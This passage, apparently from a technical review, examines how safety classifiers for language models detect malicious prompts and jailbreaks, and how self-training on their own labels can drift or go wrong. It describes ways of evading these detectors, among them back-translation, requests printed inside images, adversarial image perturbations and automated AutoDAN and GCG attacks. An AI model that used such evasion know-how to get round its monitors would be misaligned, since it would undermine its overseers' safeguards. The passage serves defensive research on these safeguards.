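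In practice, the mislabelled prompts are the harmless prompts with the largest projections, not a random sample. If many of them are long, the network learns to flag long prompts. The network also can't correct a poor first split. When Du and colleagues trained it on pseudo-labels from other scores, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was between 57 and 69, compared with 78.64 for HaloScope's own score.

A provider could avoid much of this risk by having people label the 20 flagged prompts instead of training on them directly. In this pool, labelling those 20 would have found 5 of the 6 malicious prompts, whereas labelling 20 random prompts would most likely have found none. Because the selection doesn't depend on the existing classifier's scores, it might also find harmful prompts that the classifier scores near zero. A real log would contain many more unusual but harmless prompts, so a smaller share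 of the flagged prompts would probably be malicious.

### Source, length and style

Fang and colleagues didn't have a real deployment log, so they simulated one by mixing benchmarks. The top directions might therefore separate one benchmark from another rather than malicious prompts from harmless ones. This is a particular concern for the pair JailBreakV and GPT4V, where the malicious prompts are jailbreaks and the harmless ones come from a dataset of image captions. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, scored 84.84 on this pair with Qwen but only 52–54 on the other two. Odd wording alone is therefore enough to identify many of the jailbreaks. JailBreakV was also split at random into training and test prompts, so both sets may contain variants of the same jailbreak. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) shows that a similar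 overlap of questions can inflate the scores of detectors for false statements.

Three tests suggest that VLMGuard detects more than which benchmark a prompt came from. On VLGuard alone, where harmless and malicious prompts come from the same benchmark, it scored 91.06, compared with 84.05 for the better of two rival detectors. When Fang and colleagues trained it on VLGuard and MLLMGuard and tested it on JailBreakV and GPT4V, it scored 94.83. They also added 200 harmless exam questions from another benchmark, MMMU, to the training pool and 200 more to the test set. In activation space, these questions were farther from the usual harmless prompts than the malicious prompts were, but the final classifier still gave the questions low maliciousness scores.

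These are good controls, but they cover only one unfamiliar kind of harmless prompt, and the classifier had examples of it in training. A chatbot's log also contains poetry, source code, legal contracts and dozens of languages. Style affects the raw score. When Fang and colleagues back-translated harmless prompts, the raw scores rose and overlapped much more with those of malicious prompts. The final classifier separated the two groups better than the raw scores did.

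Probes can learn shortcuts even when their training labels are correct. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes trained on labelled malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on data similar to their training data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. Pseudo-labels based on the largest variation in the pool protect even less against such shortcuts.

VLMGuard also did much worse without images. With activations from a text-only model, it scored 79.65 on VLGuard and MSSBench, compared with 91.95 for the version that processed both text and images. Some of these prompts are malicious only when paired with the image, so the lower score probably understates how well the method would work on ordinary text. Still, this is the paper's closest test to using the method on a text chatbot's logs.

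### Attackers who know the detector

Fang and colleagues tested three ways of evading VLMGuard, all on VLGuard and MSSBench with Qwen.

In the first test, the attacker back-translated each malicious prompt into 20 variants and kept the 5 with the lowest scores. These still had an average score of 0.89 under VLMGuard, compared with 0.64 and 0.63 under two rival detectors. But the detectors' scores aren't on a common scale, and an average doesn't show how many variants would fall below VLMGuard's threshold.

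The attacker can also print the malicious request in the image and replace the written prompt with a general instruction to follow it. Under this attack, VLMGuard's AUROC rose to 95.65. This may be because the attack makes malicious prompts easy to recognise. Fang and colleagues describe converting only the malicious prompts, so a detector could do well by flagging any image of black text on a white background. Comparing these images with harmless screenshots and scanned letters would be a better test.

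The strongest attacker had full access to the detector and made many tiny changes to the image, each chosen to lower the detector's score. This reduced the AUROC from 91.95 to 82.36, while the two other detectors compared fell to about chance. The attack ran for only 20 steps and left the text unchanged. An attacker who altered both the image and the text would probably lower the AUROC further.

### Later tests of HaloScope

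The independent tests published so far appear to cover HaloScope but not VLMGuard, and their results conflict. *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (2025) reports an AUROC of 79.31 on TruthfulQA and 81.52 on another question set, TriviaQA, with Qwen2.5-7B. Its LLaMA-2 figures for these two sets are identical to those in the original paper, so they were probably copied. *DRIFT* (2026) reports scores from about 67 to 87 on four question sets, but two of the figures are the same to two decimal places for two different models, which suggests an error in the table.

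HaloScope did much worse in a broader comparison. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with HaloScope, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets. On question answering with four newer Llama and Qwen models, HaloScope averaged 57–61, while SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled data, averaged 74–81. Even perplexity, which needs no training, averaged 67–76.

Li and colleagues ran HaloScope on the final layer by default and averaged the activations over tokens, although Du and colleagues had found that middle layers work best and had used only the last token. But Li and colleagues also used the training labels to choose the number of directions, the threshold and whether a high score should mean true or false, so their version had more help from labels than the original. SAPLMA also used the final layer by default and did well, so that layer contains usable information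 about truth, but HaloScope did not detect it without training directly on the labels.

Lee and colleagues offer an explanation based on tests with matched true and false answers from three datasets. HaloScope scored 60.6, compared with 95.2 for logistic regression on labelled activations. The direction from the average true answer to the average false one accounted for less than 3% of the total variance. The two groups were only 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along it, whereas the condition from VLMGuard requires 2.8 even when the groups are the same size. A method that looks for the directions with the most variance can easily miss a difference like this, even though a method trained on labels can find it.

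HaloScope was designed for answers that the model generates itself, and Lee and colleagues note that their matched answers fall outside that setting. When they applied the direction learned from matched answers to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated, the AUROC was 47.7, no better than guessing. The directions for their three datasets were also almost at right angles to one another, so a direction that works for one kind of harm may be useless for another. A provider that tries this approach should therefore use activations from the model's own responses and check each kind of harm separately.

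## Retraining a classifier on its own labels as attacks change

A provider with a working classifier can retrain it using its own predictions as labels, which is called self-training. Ludwig and colleagues did this once, on a fixed pool of comments. A provider can also repeat it on each week's new traffic so that the classifier adapts as attacks change.

### The weekly loop

People first label an initial batch of queries, and the provider trains a classifier on them. Each week after that has four steps:

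1. The current classifier scores every new query.
2. The provider stores the verdicts as labels, and nobody checks them.
3. It adds these queries to the accumulated training set, which still includes the original human labels.
4. It trains a new classifier on the whole set and deploys it for the next week.

A classifier can learn from its own labels if attacks change gradually. Suppose a classifier scores a popular role-play jailbreak at 0.99. In April, users shorten the prompt, and the new version scores 0.80. This is still above the threshold, so the classifier labels the prompt harmful, and after retraining on that label it scores the prompt at 0.98. In May, users also change the character. The original classifier would have scored this version at 0.40 and missed it, but the retrained one scores it at 0.75 because it was trained on the April version.

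Retraining a classifier on its own labels works only if it scores each new version of the attack above the threshold when that version first appears. If the May version had appeared in April, the classifier would have labelled it harmless and then trained on that mistake.

### A dataset of dated jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested the loop on 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. They distinguish an exploit, the reusable text that gets round a model's safeguards, from a payload, the harmful request that goes with it. They covered only human-written exploits that fit in a single message and work with many payloads.

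About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted exploits and voted on them. The votes don't measure how often people used each exploit, so the team simulated usage from 188 archived copies of the site. For each day, they drew ten exploits at random. About half the draws favoured the exploits with the most net votes, to imitate novices who copy something well known. The other half favoured the exploits gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest trends. The draws picked 74 of the site's 76 suitable exploits, each about 40 times on average.

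The remaining 900 or so come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar sites, which the team relabelled. Most exploits from either source had no payload, so the team added a different harmful request from public datasets to each of these.

The harmless prompts come from WildChat. To find jailbreaks among them, Piet and colleagues ran the prompts through a small model, Mistral-7B, and read the 1,200 whose responses a moderation classifier flagged. Of these, 54 were jailbreaks. A jailbreak that failed against Mistral would have stayed in the harmless set. About one in six prompts in the finished dataset is a jailbreak, which makes self-training easier than it would be on a real log.

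### Matching human labels

The classifier was a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters. When the team trained it on the first month of data and then left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months as the attacks slowly changed.

The team compared this fixed classifier with two that they retrained every week, one on its own labels and one on human labels for every prompt. They tested each week's classifier on the following week's prompts, which it hadn't trained on. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, recall was 95.8% for the fixed classifier and 99.7% for both retrained ones. If about 3,500 of the jailbreaks date from after the first month, the fixed classifier would have missed about 147 of them and each retrained one would have missed about 11.

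In the final month, the fixed classifier's recall was 94.5%, while the self-trained classifier stayed at 99.7%, whether the team retrained it weekly or monthly. After ten months, training on its own labels had therefore not visibly harmed the classifier.

A month of this dataset contains about 390 jailbreaks on average. The same amount of human labelling would find far fewer in a real log, so collecting that many would take much more labelling.

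### Where self-training fell short

The table gives recall in the main experiment and several variations on it. The classifier is the 3-billion-parameter Llama model unless a row lists another.

| Initial human labels | Retraining | False positive rate | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One month | Weekly | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
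| One week | Weekly | 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| One month, TinyLlama | Weekly | 1% | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| One month, frozen Llama | Weekly | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With only one week of initial labels, self-training had slightly lower recall than no retraining at a false positive rate of 1% (97.5% versus 98.0%), though it did better at 0.3%. It couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. The half-point difference may be chance, because the team ran these variations only once, and the fixed classifier's recall in the main experiment had a margin of error of 2 points over ten runs. The gap between self-training and the 99.8% recall from human labels is much more convincing.

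Retraining less often also hurt the classifier that started from one week of labels. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, monthly retraining removed nearly all the benefit. Attacks have more time to change between monthly updates, so more fall below the threshold before the classifier has learned the versions in between. The classifier that started with a month of labels apparently had enough margin to handle these larger changes.

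Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing time by retraining on only the half of the data the classifier was least certain about. Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the fixed classifier's 98.0%. With only the most uncertain tenth, it fell to 96.8%. The classifier is most likely to mislabel the items it is uncertain about. Human labellers can correct those mistakes, but in self-training they stay in the training data, where the confident items help to limit their effect.

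In the frozen Llama variation, the team trained only a small classification head on top of an unchanged model, which is close to how a probe works. Its recall fell from 96.4% to 95.6% with its own labels but rose to 99.9% with human labels, the highest figure in the table. The frozen model's activations therefore contained enough information to recognise the new jailbreaks, and the errors came from the self-assigned labels. The team also trained all of TinyLlama, a model about a third the size, which gained a little from its own labels and much more from human ones. Both classifiers started with lower recall than the larger model, so more of their early labels were wrong. Evidence that a larger classifier can improve by training on its own labels therefore doesn't show that a probe can too.

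The self-trained classifier did worst on unfamiliar attacks. The team generated 2,800 prompts with AutoDAN and GCG, two methods that automatically search for text that gets round a model's safeguards. The training data contained no such prompts, and the classifier caught only 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the successful GCG prompts. If these attacks had appeared in live traffic, the loop would have labelled most of them harmless.

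### Detecting jailbreaks by their effects

Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring, to find attacks like these. It tests whether a prompt can make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, which a jailbreak has to do. The system needs no training and doesn't depend on how a prompt is worded.

The system starts with prompts that have already drawn a harmful response, according to a moderation classifier. A language model then separates the suspected exploit from the harmful request. The system combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the responses cover at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the original prompt.

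The system counts kinds of harm rather than harmful responses because, with a long prompt, the model sometimes ignores the substituted request and answers the original one again. All ten responses may then be harmful, but they contain the same kind of harm, so the prompt isn't flagged.

Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful response, at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 81.5% of all jailbreaks, but many of those it missed hadn't drawn a harmful response. Its performance stayed constant over the ten months. On the automated attacks, it caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts, about five times as many as the self-trained classifier. Most of these misses happened because the language model couldn't separate the exploit from the payload when part of the prompt was nonsense.

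There is less evidence that active monitoring helps with ordinary jailbreaks, because the self-trained classifier's recall of 99.8% left only about seven misses. Of those misses, 57% had produced a harmful response, and active monitoring caught 75% of these. The percentages fit four harmful responses, of which monitoring caught three.

The false positives came from two main sources. Mistral sometimes answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so it may answer the substituted ones too. The moderation classifier also flagged some harmless texts that contained words like "wound" or "abuse".

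A false positive rate of 1% is too high for the monitor to label traffic automatically. If one prompt in 1,000 were a successful jailbreak, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to show possible new attacks to analysts, who could then add confirmed examples to the classifier's training set. The monitor works only after the model has responded, and it misses exploits written for a single payload. A provider would probably also have to run the tests on its own model, since an exploit that works on a current model may fail on Mistral.

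### Do the 2023 results apply in 2026?

How well self-training works depends on how much attacks change between updates. If the same gradual change happened seven times as fast, a provider could compensate by retraining daily instead of weekly. But retraining more often doesn't help with an attack that looks nothing like earlier ones.

Attacks in the dataset may have changed more gradually than attacks do today. The same 74 exploits recurred with only the payload changed, because the team drew them from a public list. An attacker who asks a language model to reword an exploit before each use produces much more variety. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the classifier, which is unlikely in real use.

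The dataset also leaves out many difficult harmless prompts. It excludes JailbreakHub's harmless prompts because most came from forums about role-play and world-building, which aren't typical of how people use chatbots. It also excludes more than 1,000 role-play prompts designed to produce explicit stories. These exclusions were reasonable, but the excluded prompts resemble jailbreaks, so the classifier's false positive rate might be higher on a service where role-play is popular.

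Current models are also harder to attack with a prompt copied from a website. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes great improvements in safeguards, although testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. As old exploits stop working, attackers have more reason to look for new ones.

The best recent evidence comes from a product in use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updated a 1.7-billion-parameter safety classifier from April to June 2026. In two months, the company found 15 new kinds of threat that the classifier handled badly. The paper describes six in detail. Three were jailbreak techniques: rewriting requests in classical Chinese, role-play, and hiding requests in mathematical symbols. The other three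 were new categories of harmful content, including help with gambling.

The original classifier's labels would have been poor training data for at least two of these threats. It caught only 42.6% of the harmful gambling prompts, so self-training would have labelled the other 57.4% harmless. On role-play, it caught 97.4% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones, so retraining on those labels would have taught it to block most role-play.

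Sangfor selected these six threats because classifiers struggled with them, so we can't infer from them how well self-training would work on the rest of its traffic. Still, they show that in 2026, roughly every four days, a classifier can face a new threat that it can't label reliably.

New categories of harm are especially difficult for self-training. Piet and colleagues assumed that a prompt's correct label never changes, but some labels do change when a provider or regulator adds a category. The old classifier wasn't trained to flag the newly banned prompts.

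### Noticing and confirming new attacks

One alternative to relying on the classifier's verdicts is to look for prompts unlike its training data. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) started by showing how badly a fixed classifier can fail against jailbreaks. LlamaGuard, Meta's open-weight classifier, caught 72% of a set of harmful requests, but 50%, 20% and 12% when the team disguised the same requests with each of three kinds of jailbreak.

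AdaptiveGuard measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from those of known safe and unsafe prompts. If the distance is large, it treats the prompt as a new jailbreak and updates the classifier. In tests with ten kinds of attack, it needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance on each. However, these updates used only jailbreaks that the system had recognised as unfamiliar. A real log also contains unfamiliar harmless prompts, and an automatic update could teach the classifier to block them.

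The method can also miss harmful prompts that look ordinary. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their six threats, it never reacted to two of the new categories, misinformation about territorial sovereignty and misinformation about physical harm. Its F1 on the first was 0.19, compared with 0.99 for Sangfor's updated classifier. Ming and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, but it is plausible that AdaptiveGuard failed to react because nothing in the form of these prompts suggests an attack.

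*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) looks for novelty across a series of attack prompts instead of judging each one alone. Its two detectors detected 46% and 65% of unfamiliar attack methods. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that measures of overall change in traffic can also miss new harm, since the classifier may miss more harmful content while the text as a whole hardly changes.

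Sangfor has human reviewers confirm each new threat. The reviewers learn of new jailbreaks from customers, internal testing, research papers and security forums. To find new categories of harm, the system also groups conversations that are far from the training data and sends the reviewers any group of at least 30. Once they confirm a threat, language models write training examples for it. The labels come from how the system creates the examples and from a separate check, so they don't depend on the old classifier's verdicts.

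Each update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did everything by hand. The system handled 14 of the 15 threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Ming and colleagues keep the human check partly because it makes the process harder for attackers to poison.

At two hours per threat, avoiding human labels altogether no longer saves much. Earlier work also suggests that a few confirmed examples can be enough. In *Rapid Response* (2024), fine-tuning a classifier on one example of each attack strategy cut the success rate of those attacks more than 15-fold. It helped less against variants of the attacks, and the system generally refused more harmless WildChat queries afterwards.

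Two other features of Sangfor's update process would be useful in self-training. The company trains each new version from the same base model on data from all rounds so far, so it can discard a bad round completely. It also deploys a new version only if it reaches an F1 of at least 0.95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The loop Piet and colleagues tested had no such check before deployment.

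Ming and colleagues also found that a classifier needs easy examples. Training on only the new examples that the old classifier got wrong or classified with low confidence, instead of on all the new examples, lowered F1 from 0.97 to 0.90 on gambling and from 0.98 to 0.89 on role-play. These labels didn't come from the old classifier, so wrong labels may not be the only reason that training on uncertain data hurt in the 2023 experiment.

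### Corrections from users

Users can also provide information that the classifier lacks. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for AI agents at organisations with their own rules about privacy and acceptable actions. Users report wrong decisions, and a language model turns the reports into written rules. The classifier stays fixed but receives the relevant rules when it judges a similar case.

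The system relies on a general rule only once enough reports support it. It estimates the chance that the rule is right and uses a lower bound on that estimate. The lower bound at the 5% level is 0.22 after one supporting report and 0.76 after ten, assuming no reports against the rule. In simulations, the system still worked well when 20% of the reports were wrong.

Self-training turns a classifier's mistakes into training labels, and it has no equivalent of user reports to correct them. User reports are little help against jailbreaks, however, because users who jailbreak a model have no reason to report it.

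### Changes in the monitored model

A classifier that reads another model's internal representations can also fail when that model changes, even if the attacks stay the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested this by adding artificial shifts to a model's embeddings while leaving the classifier unchanged. With the largest shift, predictions made with 90% confidence were right only 56% of the time.

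Real model updates may change embeddings in other ways, so this figure isn't a forecast. It does suggest that continuing to self-train a probe after an update is risky, since even its confident labels may be wrong. Before self-training resumes, a provider can rerun the original human-labelled prompts through the new model and train a fresh probe on the resulting embeddings.

### Testing the loop on a provider's own log

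Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment on dated traffic from 2026. Newer studies of shifts in traffic often create the shift artificially. For example, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) inserts real jailbreaks into a stream of prompts from a chosen point, so it doesn't show how quickly attacks change in practice.

A provider could run the missing test on its own log, if its terms allow it. It could train a classifier on an early month of prompts labelled by people, then retrain a copy each week on the copy's own labels for the following months, and compare that copy with the original. People would then label a sample of the prompts on which the two classifiers disagree and some that both passed. These labels would show whether self-training had corrected more errors than it introduced.

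## How errors in self-assigned labels grow

In the ten-month jailbreak experiment, a classifier retrained weekly on its own labels did as well as one retrained on human labels. But about one in six prompts in that dataset was a jailbreak. Attacks are far rarer in most deployment logs, where the same classifier would produce much worse training labels.

### Precision at low prevalence

The precision of positive pseudo-labels (those that mark an item as harmful) depends on the prevalence π, the classifier's recall r and its false positive rate f:

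precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that is harmless but flagged. The self-trained classifier that Piet and colleagues tested had a recall of 99.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table applies those rates to a million prompts, first at the dataset's prevalence and then at a hypothetical 0.01%.

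| | Prevalence 16.6% | Prevalence 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 166,000 | 100 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | about 165,500 | about 100 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | about 830 | about 1,000 |
| Precision of positive pseudo-labels | 99.5% | 9% |

This calculation assumes that the classifier's recall and false positive rate would stay the same on other traffic. If a stricter threshold cut the false positive rate to 0.001% and recall to 80%, the classifier would make 80 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, for a precision of 89%. However, the other 20 attacks would enter the training set labelled as harmless. To reach 99.5% precision at this prevalence without losing recall, the classifier could flag only about one harmless prompt in two million.

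Something similar has happened in malware detection. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that retrained on its own labels. When later researchers tested it with a realistic ratio of harmless apps to malware, its performance suddenly collapsed, which malware researchers call self-poisoning. *LFreeDA* (2025), a newer detector, avoids repeated self-training because wrong labels spread quickly when malware changes a lot.

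Low precision doesn't always ruin a training set. In one VLMGuard experiment, the network ranked prompts well even though most of its "malicious" pseudo-labels were wrong, possibly because the mislabelled prompts had little in common. But a classifier's own false positives often share whatever misled it. If most of the 1,000 wrongly flagged prompts are role-play stories, the next classifier learns to treat role-play as harmful.

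### Why retraining keeps a confident error

Suppose a nurse asks about the lethal dose of a painkiller, and the classifier gives this harmless question a 0.95 probability of being harmful. Training with cross-entropy loss pushes the classifier's raw score in proportion to the label minus the predicted probability. With a human label of 0, the difference would be −0.95, which pushes the score down strongly. With the classifier's own label of 1, it is +0.05, which pushes the score up slightly. After retraining, the probability might be 0.97, so the question gets the same wrong label with more confidence. Some methods use the probability itself as a soft pseudo-label instead of rounding it to 1. The difference is then zero, so the error doesn't change.

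Only other items in the training set can correct the mistake. Enough human-labelled questions from nurses would pull the score down, but they have less influence as self-labelled data accumulates. If a provider starts with 5,000 human labels and adds 100,000 self-labelled prompts a week, human labels make up about 5% of the training set after one week and 0.1% after a year.

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) define confirmation bias as a network's overfitting to its own wrong pseudo-labels. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it became much more certain of its wrong predictions as training went on.

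Arazo and colleagues tested two remedies. The first put at least 16 human-labelled images in every batch of 100. With 500 labels in total, a random batch would have contained only about one. The second, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions, which discourages extreme confidence. The table gives the error rates.

| Method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
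|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

A fixed core of human labels therefore helped most when labels were scarce. But repeating the same few images too often did harm. The error with 500 labels was 19.4% when each batch had at least 64 labelled images.

A smaller network with the same settings had an error of 29.5%, because it fitted the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the labelled images. Stronger regularisation brought its error down to 10.9%. In the ten-month jailbreak experiment, the smaller model, TinyLlama, also gained much less from its own labels than the larger Llama model did.

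These experiments used images with equal numbers in each class, so the gains may not carry over to a log with very few harmful examples. But including some human-labelled examples in every batch is easy and isn't specific to images. Mixup is harder to apply to text because sentences can't be averaged, but a developer could blend their embeddings or, for a probe, their activations.

### Missed attacks and shrinking classes

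Retraining can also remove the few correct labels that a new attack receives. Piet and colleagues generated 1,600 AutoDAN prompts, including some that drew no harmful response, and their self-trained classifier flagged only 9% of the full set. If those prompts had arrived in live traffic, about 140 would have entered the training set as harmful and about 1,460 as harmless.

If the next classifier can't distinguish the two groups, the best it can do is score every AutoDAN prompt at about 0.09. With a threshold of 0.5, it then labels them all harmless, so the following week's training data contains no new AutoDAN prompts labelled harmful.

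*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) explains this effect with photographs of health workers, two thirds of whom are nurses and one third doctors. Nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two groups, so a classifier that picks the more probable label labels everyone a nurse. If it retrains on those labels, the doctors gradually disappear from the data. A classifier that labelled a random third as doctors would preserve the proportions, although many individual labels would be wrong. For a safety classifier, soft pseudo-labels would also preserve the class proportions.

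They also tested this on real photographs. For activities where about 70% of the human labels were female, the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new images and people labelled 20%, that rate rose to 97%. When people labelled half of the new images, it still rose to 95%.

Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. In another of their experiments, half of the images showed dogs and the rest showed nine other classes. Over 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the labels, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points because the training set grew, but the share of images the model labelled as dogs also rose by 0.8 points. Similarly, a safety classifier's overall accuracy could improve because it gets better at recognising harmless prompts, even as it gets worse at recognising a rare harm.

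Rare classes start at a disadvantage in self-training. In *CReST*, Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) used FixMatch to train a classifier on images in which the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. The classifier recognised 98.5% of test images from the most common class but only 8.4% of those from the rarest. It labelled most of the rest as more common classes. In self-training, such mistakes add still more examples to the common classes.

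A single confidence threshold makes this worse. *Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Semi-Supervised Learning* (Lovitt, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly all the pseudo-labels above its threshold belonged to the class with the most labelled examples, and that the imbalance grew with each round. Balanced labels don't fully prevent such imbalance. The classifier Ludwig and colleagues trained on balanced labels still favoured "harmless", most of all among its most confident pseudo-labels.

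### Separate thresholds for each class

One remedy is to accept harmful pseudo-labels at lower confidence than harmless ones. Alam and colleagues did this for malware, where new versions of malicious programs tend to get lower scores. Their tuned thresholds on one Android dataset were 0.63–0.70 for malware and 0.96–0.98 for harmless apps. Each month, the method moves each threshold partway towards the classifier's average confidence on the apps it assigns to that class.

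Using the high harmless threshold for both classes instead raised the share of malware that a neural network missed from 21.4% to 25.1% and lowered its false positive rate from 0.66% to 0.50%. For XGBoost, another type of classifier, the share of missed malware rose only from 16.0% to 16.8%.

The lower threshold for malware also lets in more wrong labels, which became more common over time, especially after four years. Over the whole test, XGBoost's false positive rate was 2.26% with self-training and 0.97% without it. About 7% of the apps in that test were malware. If only 0.01% of prompts were harmful, accepting "harmful" labels at 0.65 confidence would probably fill the training set with harmless prompts labelled as harmful.

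*CReST* keeps every pseudo-label for the rarest class but only the most confident ones for the other classes, with a smaller share kept for more common classes. With a 200-to-1 imbalance, this raised accuracy from 59.7% to 64.1%. The method relies on the rare pseudo-labels being accurate. When the training data had a 100-to-1 imbalance, their precision was 97.7%, but this was measured on a test set with equal numbers in each class. If the false positive rate stayed the same, precision in the unbalanced training pool would be about 60%, though this estimate is rough because it rests on about two wrongly labelled test images.

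A stronger version also adjusts the classifier's predictions so that the share of each class moves towards its share of the labelled set. This raised accuracy to 67.7%, but it could make the classifier less accurate for a safety team that uses active learning. If 40% of the team's labelled items are harmful because it searched for harmful examples, the adjustment would push the classifier towards labelling 40% of the logged traffic as harmful. The target shares should come from a random sample of traffic.

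### When self-training removes wrong labels

Self-training can also correct errors. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that a new classifier can be more accurate than the pseudo-labels it trains on. The proof treats two items as neighbours if small alterations can make them overlap, and it needs four conditions:

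- The pseudo-labels are wrong for less than a third of the items in each true class.
- Each class is well connected. Any small group of items within a class, up to the share that is mislabelled, has a neighbourhood in that class more than three times as large as the group itself. The exact factor is called the expansion, c.
- Small alterations rarely change an item's true class. The share of items for which they can is at most μ.
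- Training rewards the classifier both for matching the pseudo-labels and for giving altered copies of an item the same label.

The new classifier's error is then bounded by

error ≤ (2 / (c − 1)) × pseudo-label error + (2c / (c − 1)) × μ

In the proof, c can't exceed one divided by the largest fraction of any class that is mislabelled. With c = 5, μ = 0.1% and pseudo-labels that are wrong 10% of the time, the new error is at most 5.25%. At c = 3, the first term equals the original error, so the proof requires c to be greater than 3.

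A small group of mislabelled items has many correctly labelled neighbours. A classifier that treats neighbours alike can match either the group's wrong labels or the larger number of correct labels around them, so it fits the data better by correcting the group.

Safety data meet these conditions only sometimes. The jailbreak classifier missed 0.3% of familiar attacks, well under a third. But Sangfor's classifier missed 57.4% of harmful gambling prompts, so the first condition fails if those prompts count as a separate class.

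New attacks can fail the second condition even when the classifier misses few attacks overall. For example, if nothing else resembles an automated attack full of nonsense text, its neighbourhood contains only itself and its expansion is 1, whereas variants of a known role-play jailbreak have plenty of correctly labelled neighbours. Two questions about toxic gas that differ only in the user's purpose violate the third condition, because a small change of wording can change the correct label. The weekly loop that Piet and colleagues tested lacks the consistency term in the fourth condition, although FixMatch has a similar one.

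Even if all four conditions hold, the theorem guarantees little about detecting rare harm. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% produces wrong pseudo-labels for about 0.1% of prompts. With c = 5 and μ = 0, the theorem guarantees a new error of at most 0.05%. A classifier that flagged nothing would have an error of only 0.01%, so a classifier could meet the guarantee and still miss every attack.

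The theorem also assumes a single round of training on traffic that doesn't change. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) analyses repeated rounds on slowly changing data. Its upper limit on the error grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and in one of its examples the error itself grows that fast, even with unlimited unlabelled data. An error of 0.3% that grew by a tenth each week would reach about 12% after nine months. The jailbreak classifier's recall stayed at 99.7% over a similar period, so this worst case is not inevitable. However, its attacks came from a public list of recurring exploits, which a provider can't count on.

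### Fresh human labels

Adding new human labels each round limits how far errors can build up. Taori and Hashimoto track a statistic such as the share of items a classifier flags. Suppose that each round adds m human labels and k model labels, and that each newly trained model shifts the statistic by at most δ from its value in the training data. The total shift then stays below

((m + k) / m) × δ

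no matter how many rounds follow. With 20 human labels for every 80 model labels, the multiplier is 5.

The multiplier is much larger when people label only a tiny part of a log. It is 200 with 500 human labels and 99,500 self-labels per round. A shift of 0.01 percentage points per model could accumulate to 2 percentage points, which is 50 times the prevalence of self-harm in OpenAI's prompts. Without new human labels, as in the weekly jailbreak loop, there is no such limit. The theorem also assumes that people label a random sample and that the traffic doesn't change.

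Carefully chosen human labels can help much more than this suggests. Alam and colleagues let people label 50 of roughly 1,160 Android apps each month. Labelling the 50 most uncertain apps gave an F1 of 81.3, compared with 62.5 for 50 random apps. Adding pseudo-labels for the remaining apps raised the 81.3 only to 81.7. Their method scored 57.1 without any new human labels. The 57.1 and 81.3 may not be comparable, because retraining on correct labels for every app scored only 68.3, which suggests the experiments differed in other ways. But if 50 human labels a month are affordable, they seem to help far more than the pseudo-labels.

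### Voting and human review

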